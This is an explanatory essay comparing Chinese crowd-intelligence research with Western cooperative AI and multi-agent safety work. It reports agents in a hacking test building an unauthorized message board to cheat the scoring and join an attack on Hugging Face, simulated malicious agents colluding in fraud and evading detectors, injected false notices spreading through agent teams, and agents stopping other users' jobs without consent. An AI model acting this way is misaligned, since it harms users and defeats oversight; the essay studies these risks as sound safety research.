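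Honest people also contradict each other. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had this problem when they asked a crowd how full a gym or a classroom was. Their model gives each person a bias and a level of confidence. Suppose one person reports that the gym is 80% full but usually overstates by 20 points, and another reports 40% but usually understates by 10. Correcting for these biases changes the reports to 60% and 50%, which are much closer together. According to Li and colleagues, the study's actual estimates were within 10% of the truth.

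For questions with a fixed set of answers, the usual tool is again the Dawid-Skene model. In its full form, it gives each worker a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, instead of a single reliability score. Suppose workers inspect photographs of bridges for cracks:

| Worker | Reports a crack when there is one | Reports a crack when there is none | Effect of the report on the odds of a crack |
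|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | Multiplies them by 9 |
| Nervous | 95% | 30% | Multiplies them by about 3 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | None |
| Lying | 10% | 90% | Divides them by 9 |

The last column is the first rate divided by the second. A single score would leave out some of this information. The nervous worker's reports of cracks are weak evidence, but when this worker reports no crack, the odds of a crack fall by a factor of 14 (70% divided by 5%). The liar's reports are as useful as the careful worker's once the software has established that the liar lies.

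The software has to estimate these rates from provisional answers, often the majority's. If most workers lie, it may rate the liars as honest and the honest workers as liars. Li and colleagues cite a separate method for crowds in which spammers dominate.

To combine several reports, the model multiplies their effects:

odds after the reports = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is one worker's entry in the last column. The multiplication is valid only if workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose eleven people answer a yes-or-no question on their own, and each is right 70% of the time. A majority of them is right about 92% of the time. If ten of them copy the first, the group is right only when that person is, which is 70% of the time. Far fewer copiers can do most of the damage:

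| People who copy the first person | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 5 or more | 70% |

Five are enough to remove the whole benefit because, together with the person they copy, they cast six of the eleven votes.

The false confidence may be worse than the lost accuracy, because someone who sees only the formula's odds has no reason to check the answer. If all eleven people agree and each report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, the formula gives odds of about 11,000 to 1. But the true odds are only 7 to 3 if ten of them copied the eleventh.

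Researchers at the University of Illinois addressed copying in a 2014 study of Twitter posts about Hurricane Sandy. They sorted users into groups, each around a leader whose posts the others repeated. Their model treated the leader as an independent witness and estimated how likely each follower was to copy. Li and colleagues report that it reached up to 90% accuracy, while methods that ignored social ties reached only 60%. The study is still good evidence that copying matters in practice. However, the researchers could see who followed whom on Twitter, and many organizers have no such record, for example when people repeat something from television or a private chat.

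Members of a crowd can also make the same mistake without copying one another. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu in the United States from people's searches, and it generally overestimated how many doctor visits were for flu-like illness. Li and colleagues attribute this to an unreliable source. If, for example, the same news reports had prompted healthy people everywhere to look up flu, adding more searches would not have corrected the estimate.

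Current research has moved to harder tasks, such as translation and story writing. Chai, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Quality control in open-ended crowdsourcing*, point out that the standard methods assume independent answers, a limited set of possible answers and exactly one correct answer. These tasks don't meet those conditions, so researchers often measure how similar the answers are instead. That can reward copying too. If two workers paste a sentence into the same translation program and a third translates it without one, a system that picks the translation most like the others will pick the program's.

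Chai and colleagues define quality as conformance to the requester's requirements, and they leave security and reliability out of their survey. Under that definition, a crowd's work can be high quality even if the requester's aims are harmful.

### What did the ministry want from AI safety research?

The science ministry (科技部) shifted its focus from unreliable people to unreliable models in task 2.1 of its 2020 call, on AI safety theory and a verification platform. The task covers both safety and security, which share one word in Chinese (安全).

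Much of what the ministry wanted concerned proof and testing. It wanted formal methods to establish, among other things, whether a complex system can ever reach a given state, such as a robot arm moving while a person is inside its cage. For systems too complicated for proofs, it listed several kinds of software test. In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to several programs and checks whether their outputs differ. In mutation testing, a tester adds small faults to a program to find out whether the existing tests detect them. The ministry also wanted learning methods that researchers could certify as resistant to malicious inputs.

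The targets included:

- formal verification of at least three common deep learning models and one development framework, with at least a million parameters
- tests of defenses and performance on networks with more than 100 million parameters, in close to real time
- support for at least three hardware environments
- a platform on which attackers and defenders of AI systems could compete in simulation

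A million parameters was a low requirement for model size even then. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had 175 billion. But proofs about neural networks become much harder as the networks grow, so the ministry was probably being realistic.

Crowd intelligence appears once in the task, in the target for at least three automated attack and defense techniques. The wording, 具有群体智能鲁棒性构造, is ambiguous. It could mean techniques that make a crowd robust, or techniques that use a crowd, such as several models that vote, to make an AI system robust. The second reading fits better, because nothing else in the task deals with groups.

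If that reading is right, the ministry was relying on the benefit that copying destroys. Models trained on similar data can all fail on the same malicious input, just as eleven people can all believe the same false report. Differential testing has the same weakness because it looks for disagreements between programs and so misses any error they all make.

### From crowds of people to teams of language models

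In 2024, Wu and colleagues expected large language models to move the field from specialized multi-agent systems to more general, "social" ones, in which agents with humanlike understanding handle changing tasks together. The study mentions hallucination once, as a problem in large models that open-source communities could help to cure (治愈幻觉). It does not discuss what happens when one agent builds on another's hallucination.

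*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy agents, describes two ways a group of agents can agree on something false. Agents with the same base model, training or prompts tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is no longer good evidence. Agents also shift toward whatever the others appear to believe, which makes that belief look more popular. According to the framework, both problems can also weaken a language model assigned to check the group's work.

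These are the old problems of people relying on the same source or copying each other's answers, but they may be worse for agents. Eleven strangers on the Internet have at least read different things, whereas an operator can easily start eleven copies of one model. The operator then pays for eleven answers, and a vote among them will remove some random errors but do little about a mistake that the model makes every time.

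### How far does one false notice travel?

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how errors spread through six popular software frameworks for teams of agents. In some, agents work in a chain, each building on the last one's output. In others, a manager distributes the work, or all agents read each other's messages. The researchers gave the agent that starts the work a plausible but outdated notice that some data had moved, then counted how many agents came to rely on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

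In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer. This was a severe test because the notice was in the first agent's system-level instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final product. When they presented the claim as company policy or as an urgent security matter, it corrupted more than three quarters of the final products in five frameworks and roughly a third to a half in the sixth, CrewAI.

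How far an error spread also depended on where it began. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks with a manager, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of them. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. These results suggest a weakness in Pan Yunhe's proposal to give a collective a coordinator with all the information. The coordinator can stop a worker's mistake from spreading, but nobody is in the same position to stop a mistake made by the coordinator.

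The team also proposed a mathematical model, which it adapted from the study of contagion. While few agents have adopted an error, their number changes each round by a factor of about

1 − δ + βρ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the error after reading it in another agent's output, and δ is the chance that an agent that has the error drops it in a given round. The term ρ measures how tightly the network is connected, and is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which. With five agents, ρ is 4 if each reads the other four, and 1 if they form a ring in which each reads only one neighbor.

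Suppose β is 10% and δ is 20%. In the fully connected team the factor is 1 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the error spreads. In the ring it is 0.9, so the error dies out, even though β and δ are the same. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to a decentralized team, they got a β of 37% and a δ of 2.5%. In a given round, an agent was about 15 times as likely to pick up the error from one affected colleague as to drop it.

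In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the factor is never above 1 and the formula predicts no growth. Yet the experiments with chain-like frameworks showed that a chain can pass an error from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues describe their risk indicator as a heuristic, not a guarantee, and it would be better not to use it for one-way chains.

### Seeing an error and stopping it

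As a remedy, the team built a software layer between the agents. It breaks each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that follow from the record pass through, and claims that contradict it go back to the sender with the evidence. The software has a fast setting, which only labels the remaining claims as uncertain, and a strict one, which checks them all against outside information.

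| Defense | Final products free of the error | Products that are also usable | Tokens per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Control-flow guard, which checks who passes work to whom | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |
| New layer, fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| New layer, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

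Tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, so their number is a rough measure of cost. Counting errors isn't enough, because AGrail and the control-flow guard prevented most of them largely by stopping the work, as the second column shows. The averages also make the new layer look slightly better than it is, because in LangGraph even the strict setting let one kind of attack through in almost a quarter of runs.

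The most instructive result came from switching off parts of the layer. Without any defense, 2.2% of the final products were free of the error. When the layer could detect false claims but not block them, the figure was 3.1%, and the team used almost five times as many tokens. Detection alone was almost useless in this test, which matters for any plan that has people only watch a collective through a dashboard.

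*INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a different defense, in which a language model rewrites agents' replies to remove harmful content. It outperformed earlier defenses against three kinds of attack, with agents built on two different models. But the rewriting model is also instructed to remove illogical or imprecise content, so if it makes the same mistake as the group, it may remove a correct objection.

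### What can a group of deceptive agents do?

The agents that pass on false claims in these studies are not malicious, but researchers in Shanghai have studied groups of agents that are. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones, whose operators had told them to spread misinformation. In a second setting, an online marketplace, the malicious agents promoted dishonest sellers. Both kinds of agent ran on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and only about 2% of them were active at each step. The team repeated each experiment ten times.

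The main comparison was between malicious groups with and without a leader. The leader assigned tasks to the other agents. Agents in the leaderless group could recognize posts by other members and decided for themselves whether to support them. The leaderless group did more harm in both settings. Ren and colleagues explain that its members tried a wider range of tactics, while members of the led group became more and more alike. A cleverer leader might have done better, so the result may be due as much to this particular leader as to leadership in general.

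The crowd intelligence program's plans present self-organization as a strength, but the same self-organization that helps a volunteer project survive the loss of a few members also helps a group of fraudsters survive a few bans.

The researchers tried three countermeasures in both settings:

- **Advance warning.** Ordinary agents saw factual information about common false claims beforehand. This helped somewhat.
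- **Labels.** Halfway through, every malicious post received a warning. This worked best, but the team simply assumed that a platform could identify all such posts.
- **Bans.** Every ten steps, a detector based on GPT-4 looked for malicious agents and removed them. This worked better than advance warnings and less well than labels.

The agents adapted to the labels by writing new posts in more careful language. After bans, the remaining agents behaved more like ordinary users, and the detector found a smaller and smaller share of them.

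The detector's accuracy averaged 94.7% early on and 91.3% near the end. Only one agent in ten is malicious at the start, so if accuracy means the share of all agents classified correctly, a detector that never banned anyone would score 90% at that point.

In a later study of financial fraud, *When AI Agents Collude Online*, the same group (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) put ten malicious agents among 100 ordinary ones and covered 28 common kinds of fraud, from fake investments to fake charities. Agents could post publicly and talk in private. With malicious agents built on the DeepSeek-R1 model, 41% of the ordinary agents lost money to them. When the malicious agents could not share information and coordinate in private, the figure was 17%.

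This test isolates collusion better than most, because only the private channel changed. In a reverse auction, colluding bidders raise the price the buyer pays. The colluders in this test made a deception more convincing, for instance by supporting one another's public posts.

The victims were language models too, and the choice of model made a large difference. Against agents built on DeepSeek-V3, 11% of the victims lost money when they ran on a mid-sized Qwen model, but only 1% when they also ran on DeepSeek-V3. The percentages therefore tell us little about how many people would fall for the same fraud. They are more useful for comparing remedies:

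| Remedy, with DeepSeek-V3 as the malicious model | Ordinary agents defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels | 10% | 50.0% |
| A monitor that removes suspicious agents | 3% | 6.7% |
| All ordinary agents warn one another | 2% | 12.5% |

The effect of the labels is doubtful, because the drop from 15% to 10% could be partly chance. In other parts of the study with the same ratio of malicious to ordinary agents and no remedy, DeepSeek-V3 agents defrauded only 11% or 12% of ordinary agents. The other two effects are much larger. The monitor caught about three quarters of the malicious agents and removed no innocent ones.

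Mutual warnings worked almost as well when only half of the ordinary agents took part. This is encouraging for the crowd intelligence program, because the crowd can defend itself without giving one monitor the power to remove members. But members need to be independent enough to notice a fraud, and a malicious group could presumably send false warnings about honest agents. Ren and colleagues did not instruct their malicious agents to do this.

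The monitor may not stay effective either. In the group's misinformation study, the detector missed more agents as the remaining agents changed their behavior. The fraud study does not report comparable results over time for its monitor.

### Is this research part of the program?

The authors' affiliations and acknowledgments suggest that these experiments developed alongside the crowd intelligence program. Ren Qibing, the first author of both Shanghai studies, works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Zheng Zhijie, who shares first authorship of the fraud study, is also affiliated with Beihang, the university of Li Wei and Wu Wenjun, but Beihang employs many researchers, so the connection is weak.

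In the fraud study's acknowledgments, Ren and colleagues thank the Shanghai laboratory, university research funds and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which gave two grants. They list no grant from the AI megaproject. So the Chinese state paid for part of this work through the foundation, its general fund for basic research.

Xie and colleagues, at the City University of Macau and Minzu University of China, treat false consensus as a security problem. They build mainly on research about attacks on language models rather than the Chinese literature on crowds.

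The ideas overlap more than the institutions do. Ren and colleagues observe that most research on societies of agents has looked at collective intelligence with beneficial aims, and they ask what happens when the aims are malicious. The megaproject's 2026 call covers a related subject. It includes a competition for tools to counter hallucinations that a chain of systems amplifies, and the layer that Xie and colleagues built would be an obvious candidate.

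The methods also differ. Li and colleagues collected evidence on human crowds, much of it from American universities, and the remedy was usually a better statistical model. The newer teams build a collective, introduce a fault and measure the damage. Such experiments are far easier with software agents than with people, because researchers can restart the agents many times and don't have to compensate participants for being deceived.

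### What if a collective resists correction?

The program's main papers on crowd intelligence hardly discuss this possibility. Li and colleagues end their 2017 survey with three challenges: adapting a crowd's organization to changing conditions, setting prices as supply and demand change, and getting work done on time. Wu and colleagues propose automatic contracts to prevent fraud and encryption to prevent the theft of private data. Both protect the collective from dishonest members or outsiders. In each case, the organizer notices a problem and changes something, and the crowd responds.

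Chen and colleagues came closer to the subject in 2021 with their research direction on "information immunity". It would be valuable for a group to be immune to false information, but immunity to new information in general would also protect any false belief the group already held.

Experiments on agents offer partial evidence that groups resist correction. Xie and colleagues use the term "consensus inertia" for the way this resistance grows as later work builds on an early mistake. In a software project, for example, a wrong assumption in the design ends up in the code and then in the tests, so fixing the design alone creates new contradictions. When they intervened at the second step, the agents had produced an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work. The average was 2.9 at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth.

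These numbers show that late corrections leave more to fix, as they would in almost any team, but not that the agents rejected a correction or returned to the error afterwards. To show that, a researcher would have to correct the group at different times and record how often the error returned.

Ren and colleagues' malicious agents learned to evade correction during the simulation, but their operators had given them a harmful goal at the outset. The experiments therefore show that a group can become harder to stop when someone gives it a harmful goal. Neither study tested whether a group with an ordinary task would resist a legitimate order to change course.

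Some defenses could themselves create resistance to correction. The layer between the agents compares every new claim with its record of confirmed ones. If a false claim gets into that record, the layer will treat a true claim that contradicts it as the error and send it back. The Dawid-Skene model has the same flaw when it rates the one worker who disagrees with ten copiers as less reliable. In both cases, someone outside the group needs to be able to overrule the record, even when every member agrees that nothing is wrong and the software that checks them detects no error.

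## How does this compare with Western cooperative AI and multi-agent safety?

Researchers in North America and Europe study collectives of AI agents mainly under two names. Cooperative AI is about how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people when their interests differ. Multi-agent safety is about what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, even if each behaves well on its own. Neither field began with a state plan, and both became organized fields after China's crowd intelligence program started.

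### The cooperative AI agenda

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, set out the field's agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They define cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find "ways to improve their joint welfare".

They thought AI researchers had paid too much attention to contests such as chess and Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such contests are unusual. There are 144 different games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes, and in the great majority of them the players have some common interest.

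Dafoe and colleagues say that agents need understanding, communication, commitment and institutions to cooperate. Suppose one driver wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic and another could make room. The first driver has to understand what the second intends and communicate the request. The second will make room only if the first can commit to moving on instead of staying in the lane. Institutions, such as traffic rules, spare drivers from negotiating each time.

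The agenda also separates an individual perspective from a planner perspective. The first is about trying to make one agent better at dealing with others, and the second is about trying to improve the welfare of a whole population through policies, institutions and central mechanisms.

The planner perspective is the closest Western counterpart to steering in the Chinese program. Dafoe and colleagues ask which "nudges and structures" would move a population in a desirable direction, and whether AI could help find the best congestion charge. Four years later, Wu and colleagues propose incentives for rush-hour drivers. Both groups also use epidemics as an example.

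The main difference is that Dafoe and colleagues take participants' preferences as given. They distinguish "vertical" problems, such as aligning a machine with the person it serves, from "horizontal" problems among several people whose wishes all count, and cooperative AI mostly addresses the horizontal ones. The Chinese science ministry's phrase "goal-guidable" could include changing what people want, which would fall outside this agenda.

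A planner still needs some measure of welfare, however, and the agenda doesn't settle who chooses it.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, turned from the abilities that agents need to the harm they might do together. The report has 44 authors and comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity. It sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

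| Failure | Agents' goals | Is cooperation desirable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two cars try to avoid each other and swerve to the same side |
| Conflict | Partly different | Yes | Everyone takes too much from a shared resource |
| Collusion | Different | No | Competing sellers keep their prices high |

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to follow the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another to follow the Indian convention of moving left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with two for models without this training. Each trained model followed its own rule correctly, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

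"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" predicts that miscoordination will become less common as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent can be better at pursuing an advantage at others' expense.

They then list seven factors that can cause these failures:

- **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others don't.
- **Network effects:** a small change in the agents or their connections can change the whole group's behavior.
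- **Selection pressures:** training and competition can favor undesirable behavior.
- **Destabilizing dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents miss mutual gains because they can't make believable promises.
- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires goals or abilities that its members lack.
- **Multi-agent security:** groups create new opportunities for attack.

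Chinese researchers have worked on several of these. Auction designers deal with information asymmetries when they try to get bidders to reveal their costs, and Xie and colleagues measured a network effect when they traced false claims through teams of agents. "Emergent agency" is the most telling entry, because in 2018 the science ministry wanted researchers to stimulate emergence. The two views are compatible, since a group can acquire both useful and harmful abilities. But Hammond and colleagues say they almost entirely neglect the benefits, whereas the main Chinese papers say little about the harms.

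### Safety when intelligence comes from many agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it may first appear in a network of specialized agents, a possibility they call "patchwork AGI". Such a network could produce a financial report that no single agent in it could produce alone, with one agent finding company filings, a second extracting the figures, a third analyzing them, and a fourth assigning the work and writing the summary.

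In the scenario Tomašev and colleagues describe, general intelligence would arise mainly "as collective intelligence". Wu and colleagues define crowd intelligence very similarly, as intelligence beyond that of an individual. The network might also hire people for narrow tasks while agents set the objectives. Li and colleagues recommended software that assigns people subtasks in 2017, but Tomašev and colleagues regard a network that sets its own objectives as a new problem for oversight.

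They propose four layers of defense: the design of the market where agents deal with one another, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market would be a sandbox, a computing environment with few, closely watched links to the outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which introduced the idea, notes that an economy of agents could also arise spontaneously and without such boundaries.

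Inside the sandbox, several mechanisms would work together:

- Each agent has an identity that leads back to a legal owner.
- People check actions before they affect real systems.
- Agents pay extra for actions that burden others, such as filling a shared database with duplicates.
- Circuit breakers slow down or stop activity when it becomes abnormal.
- An order to stop an agent also reaches any work it has passed on to others.

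Agents would also have to leave a deposit before taking on risky work, and would lose it if they acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent could gain 1,000 yuan by cheating, but has a 20% chance of being caught and losing both the gain and the deposit. The expected gain from cheating is 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 yuan, so the deposit must be more than 4,000 yuan for the expected loss, 20% of the deposit, to be larger. Like auctions, deposits work only if the agent or its owner cares about the money.

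Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that agents may act too often for people to check them, and that powerful people or the network itself could take over the central infrastructure and use it for their own ends. Developers have yet to work out many of the measures in practice.

### What did OpenAI's agents do together in July 2026?

A real collective of agents formed by accident while OpenAI was testing its models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported on it in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), summarized the report in a post with the same title.

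The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, each in a separate sandbox. One concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board without permission. More than 50 agents posted within a few hours. From July 7 to 13, about 1,200 used the board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

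The agents also divided the labor. One agent, which had a larger budget than the agent that set up the board, organized much of the cheating research. Some agents recruited others as "sacrificial" agents, which would end their own attempts so that the rest could learn from the result.

This collective had most of what the Chinese definitions require: many autonomous agents, a challenging task, an organization and an incentive, in this case the test score. Nobody had planned the organization, and it worked against the purpose of the test. The sacrifices also conflict with mechanism design's assumption that participants act in their own interest. A rule that removes any personal gain from cheating may not deter an agent that will give up its own reward for the group.

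The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, almost entirely from that one week, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has said its agents had used such boards during training since May. The investigation is therefore good evidence of how agents can organize, but not of how often they do.

### Why do teams take less care than one agent?

Agents can also do harm together without cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and all five models they tested were versions of the company's Claude.

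In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000.

The agents could not meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27:

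(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

To stay under $1,000, it could treat only 14 patients, so even perfect software would miss half of the sepsis cases.

A single agent usually favored safety more than a team of one project manager and eight programmers did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. So a developer can't predict a team's behavior from the model's ability or from a test of one agent.

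Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to someone else. Each programmer stuck to its own part, and agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it.

The researchers tested this explanation statistically. They first estimated how much better each arrangement did than the ordinary team, then checked how much of the advantage remained after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing:

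| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share of the gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points, possibly chance | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety document and lead | 32 points | 62% |

The lead was one of the programmers, who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The document set out what safety required and seems to have worked mainly by making agents more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead also improved the proposals of teams built on Opus 4.1, an older Claude model.

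The statistical link is weaker in the news task, and it doesn't prove cause and effect. Another Claude model judged whether agents had noticed or ignored a problem, and it had information about how each attempt ended, which may have influenced its judgments. The safety score also counts only missed cases, so software that treated everyone would score perfectly.

This result complicates the open-source model that Wang Huaimin describes, in which a core team reviews changes before merging them. Review alone may not be enough if each reviewer checks only one part. However, an open-source project leader is responsible for the whole product, much like the safety lead.

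### What happens when each agent serves a different person?

The agents in the sepsis task shared an assignment. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent its own user. In their 77 scenarios, users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. They tested up to five models, with either one agent per user or a single "coordinator" agent acting for everyone.

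| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Team that can exchange messages: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merge queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic, with each patient's details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% / 60% | 70% / 45% |

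In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator fulfilled one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons. With the computing budget, many agents in larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In the group orders, other agents usually sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. At the clinic, messaging sometimes made things worse. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when they could share patient notes but not send messages, and 70% of the time when they could also send messages.

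The remedies also varied in how well they worked. A team lead improved the use of the computing budget, and a lead told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four or eight. In the group orders, letting only a lead check out made almost no difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the Opus 5 attempts that had previously failed, compared with 46% for simply trying again.

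GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without those users' consent about four to seven times per attempt, and attempts with such interference usually achieved more total value than attempts without it. This shows the conflict between the group and its members especially clearly, because a planner who looked only at total value would call these attempts successful, but a user whose job was stopped probably would not. Another AI model judged whether users had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its answers against human judgments.

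The coordinator's advantage supports Pan's proposal to give collectives a second layer that has all the information. But strangers who share a resource may not agree on a coordinator, and a coordinator's mistakes can spread widely, as they did in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

### How do the two bodies of work differ?

| | Chinese crowd intelligence | Western cooperative AI and multi-agent safety |
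|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part?** | Wu and colleagues include people and robots | Dafoe and colleagues include people, machines and organizations; Srinivasan and colleagues and Paliskara and colleagues use only language-model agents |
| **Whose goal counts?** | The ministry's 2018 call has a "global goal" but does not say who sets it | Dafoe and colleagues start from each participant's preferences; Srinivasan and colleagues use a single agent's choice as the standard |
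| **Which levers?** | Li and colleagues emphasize auctions, payment and reputation | Tomašev and colleagues add deposits, taxes, identities and limits on activity |
| **What is failure?** | Li and colleagues worry mostly about unreliable answers | Hammond and colleagues name miscoordination, conflict and collusion |
| **Where do people intervene?** | In Wang Huaimin's account of open-source software, they review changes before merging them | Tomašev and colleagues want people to approve consequential actions and independent overseers to be able to step in |
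| **What has someone tested?** | Yu and colleagues recovered the rules of simulated groups; Ren and colleagues tested remedies for collusion | Srinivasan and colleagues and Paliskara and colleagues tested team structures; the full sandbox market remains a proposal |

The two sides' methods of control overlap more than the table suggests, because both use markets. Li and colleagues use a market to get good work at a fair price, while Tomašev and colleagues use one to make dangerous behavior expensive. A platform could combine the two by auctioning the work and requiring a deposit from the winner.

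Information is another means of control, and it can affect people and AI agents differently. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), drivers received a forecast of what other drivers would do. People tended to take the emptier road, while the agents tended to avoid it, probably because each expected the others to take it. More than half of the 240 people averaged under 60 minutes of travel, but none of the agents did.

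*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar problem with nine agents and two services. The group could complete eight jobs if at least six agents chose service A and at least two chose B. If each agent chose independently, with the best possible odds, the group would complete 7.4 jobs on average. If all nine always made the same choice, the group would complete at most six. In the experiments, giving agents different random numbers worked better than giving them all the same one, even though they chose each service about as often in one case as in the other.

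Wu and colleagues' traffic scheme would probably face this problem if AI agents chose routes for drivers. A city could send different advice to different cars, but it would have to explain why it sent some drivers on slower routes.

### How much of the contrast is national?

The table compares work from different years as well as different countries. Li and colleagues wrote about human crowds in 2017, before teams of language-model agents existed. Much of what they reviewed was American, including reCAPTCHA and Amazon Mechanical Turk. The classic flock models also came from outside China, as Reynolds worked in the United States and Vicsek in Hungary.

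Western researchers still work on the same subjects. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) uses Wikipedia, citizen science and collaborative software as its examples. In *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024), Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues at the University of Southern California combine independent forecasts from a diverse crowd to guide the decisions of human-machine teams.

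Western engineers can sound as interested in control as Chinese planners. Casadei (2023), at the University of Bologna, describes groups of connected devices, possibly with people in the loop, as "programmable platforms". His survey, *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, covers both robot swarms and crowds.

Luo's crowd entropy, which is meant to describe a crowd with one number, has a Western parallel. In *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) report a talk by Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute on how a few measures can summarize a system with many parts, as temperature summarizes the motion of molecules.

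Chinese researchers also study cooperation and agent safety. Jia and colleagues modeled mixed groups of people and agents, and Ren and colleagues simulated malicious agents. Ren's methods are much closer to those of Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments than to those of Li's 2017 survey. *A Survey on Agentic Service Ecosystems* (2025) builds on Li Wei's idea of crowd intelligence and calls the conflict between individual and collective benefit a core challenge for newer systems. This conflict is also the central problem of cooperative AI.

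Much of the contrast therefore disappears when similar kinds of work are compared, but the role of the state still differs. China's program began as a national plan, and its researchers apply crowd intelligence to public opinion and social order. Pan relies on the government to keep the market fair, whereas Tomašev and colleagues treat the capture of central infrastructure as a serious danger.

This difference between documents is only limited evidence of a difference in practice. OpenAI's agents formed their message board even though researchers in the same country had been writing about emergent agency and collusion for years. Google and Anthropic also sell the kinds of agents their researchers study, so they have a commercial interest in which risks and remedies get attention.

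### What could each side use from the other?

Chinese researchers could start by asking whether the members of a collective share a goal. If hospitals don't contribute to a joint model because of the cost, payments can help. Payments would not help drones that are designed to avoid each other but follow incompatible rules, and they can give colluding bidders money to split.

They could also compare each collective with a single agent. The science ministry's 2021 targets for multi-agent learning did not require the agents to outperform a single agent. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, one agent often did better than many. The comparison will not suit every task, since one drone can't search a whole valley at once.

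The most useful Western idea for unmanned swarms is probably a stop order that also applies to delegated work. If a drone has delegated the continuation of a search to a ground robot, recalling the drone should stop the robot too.

Western researchers could borrow from the Chinese work on open-source communities, where contributors earn permissions step by step. Under the shared computing budget, any agent could stop another user's job. A system could instead let new agents manage only their own jobs and give wider powers to those with a good record. This would have prevented many of the unwanted interventions, but it might also have reduced the total value.

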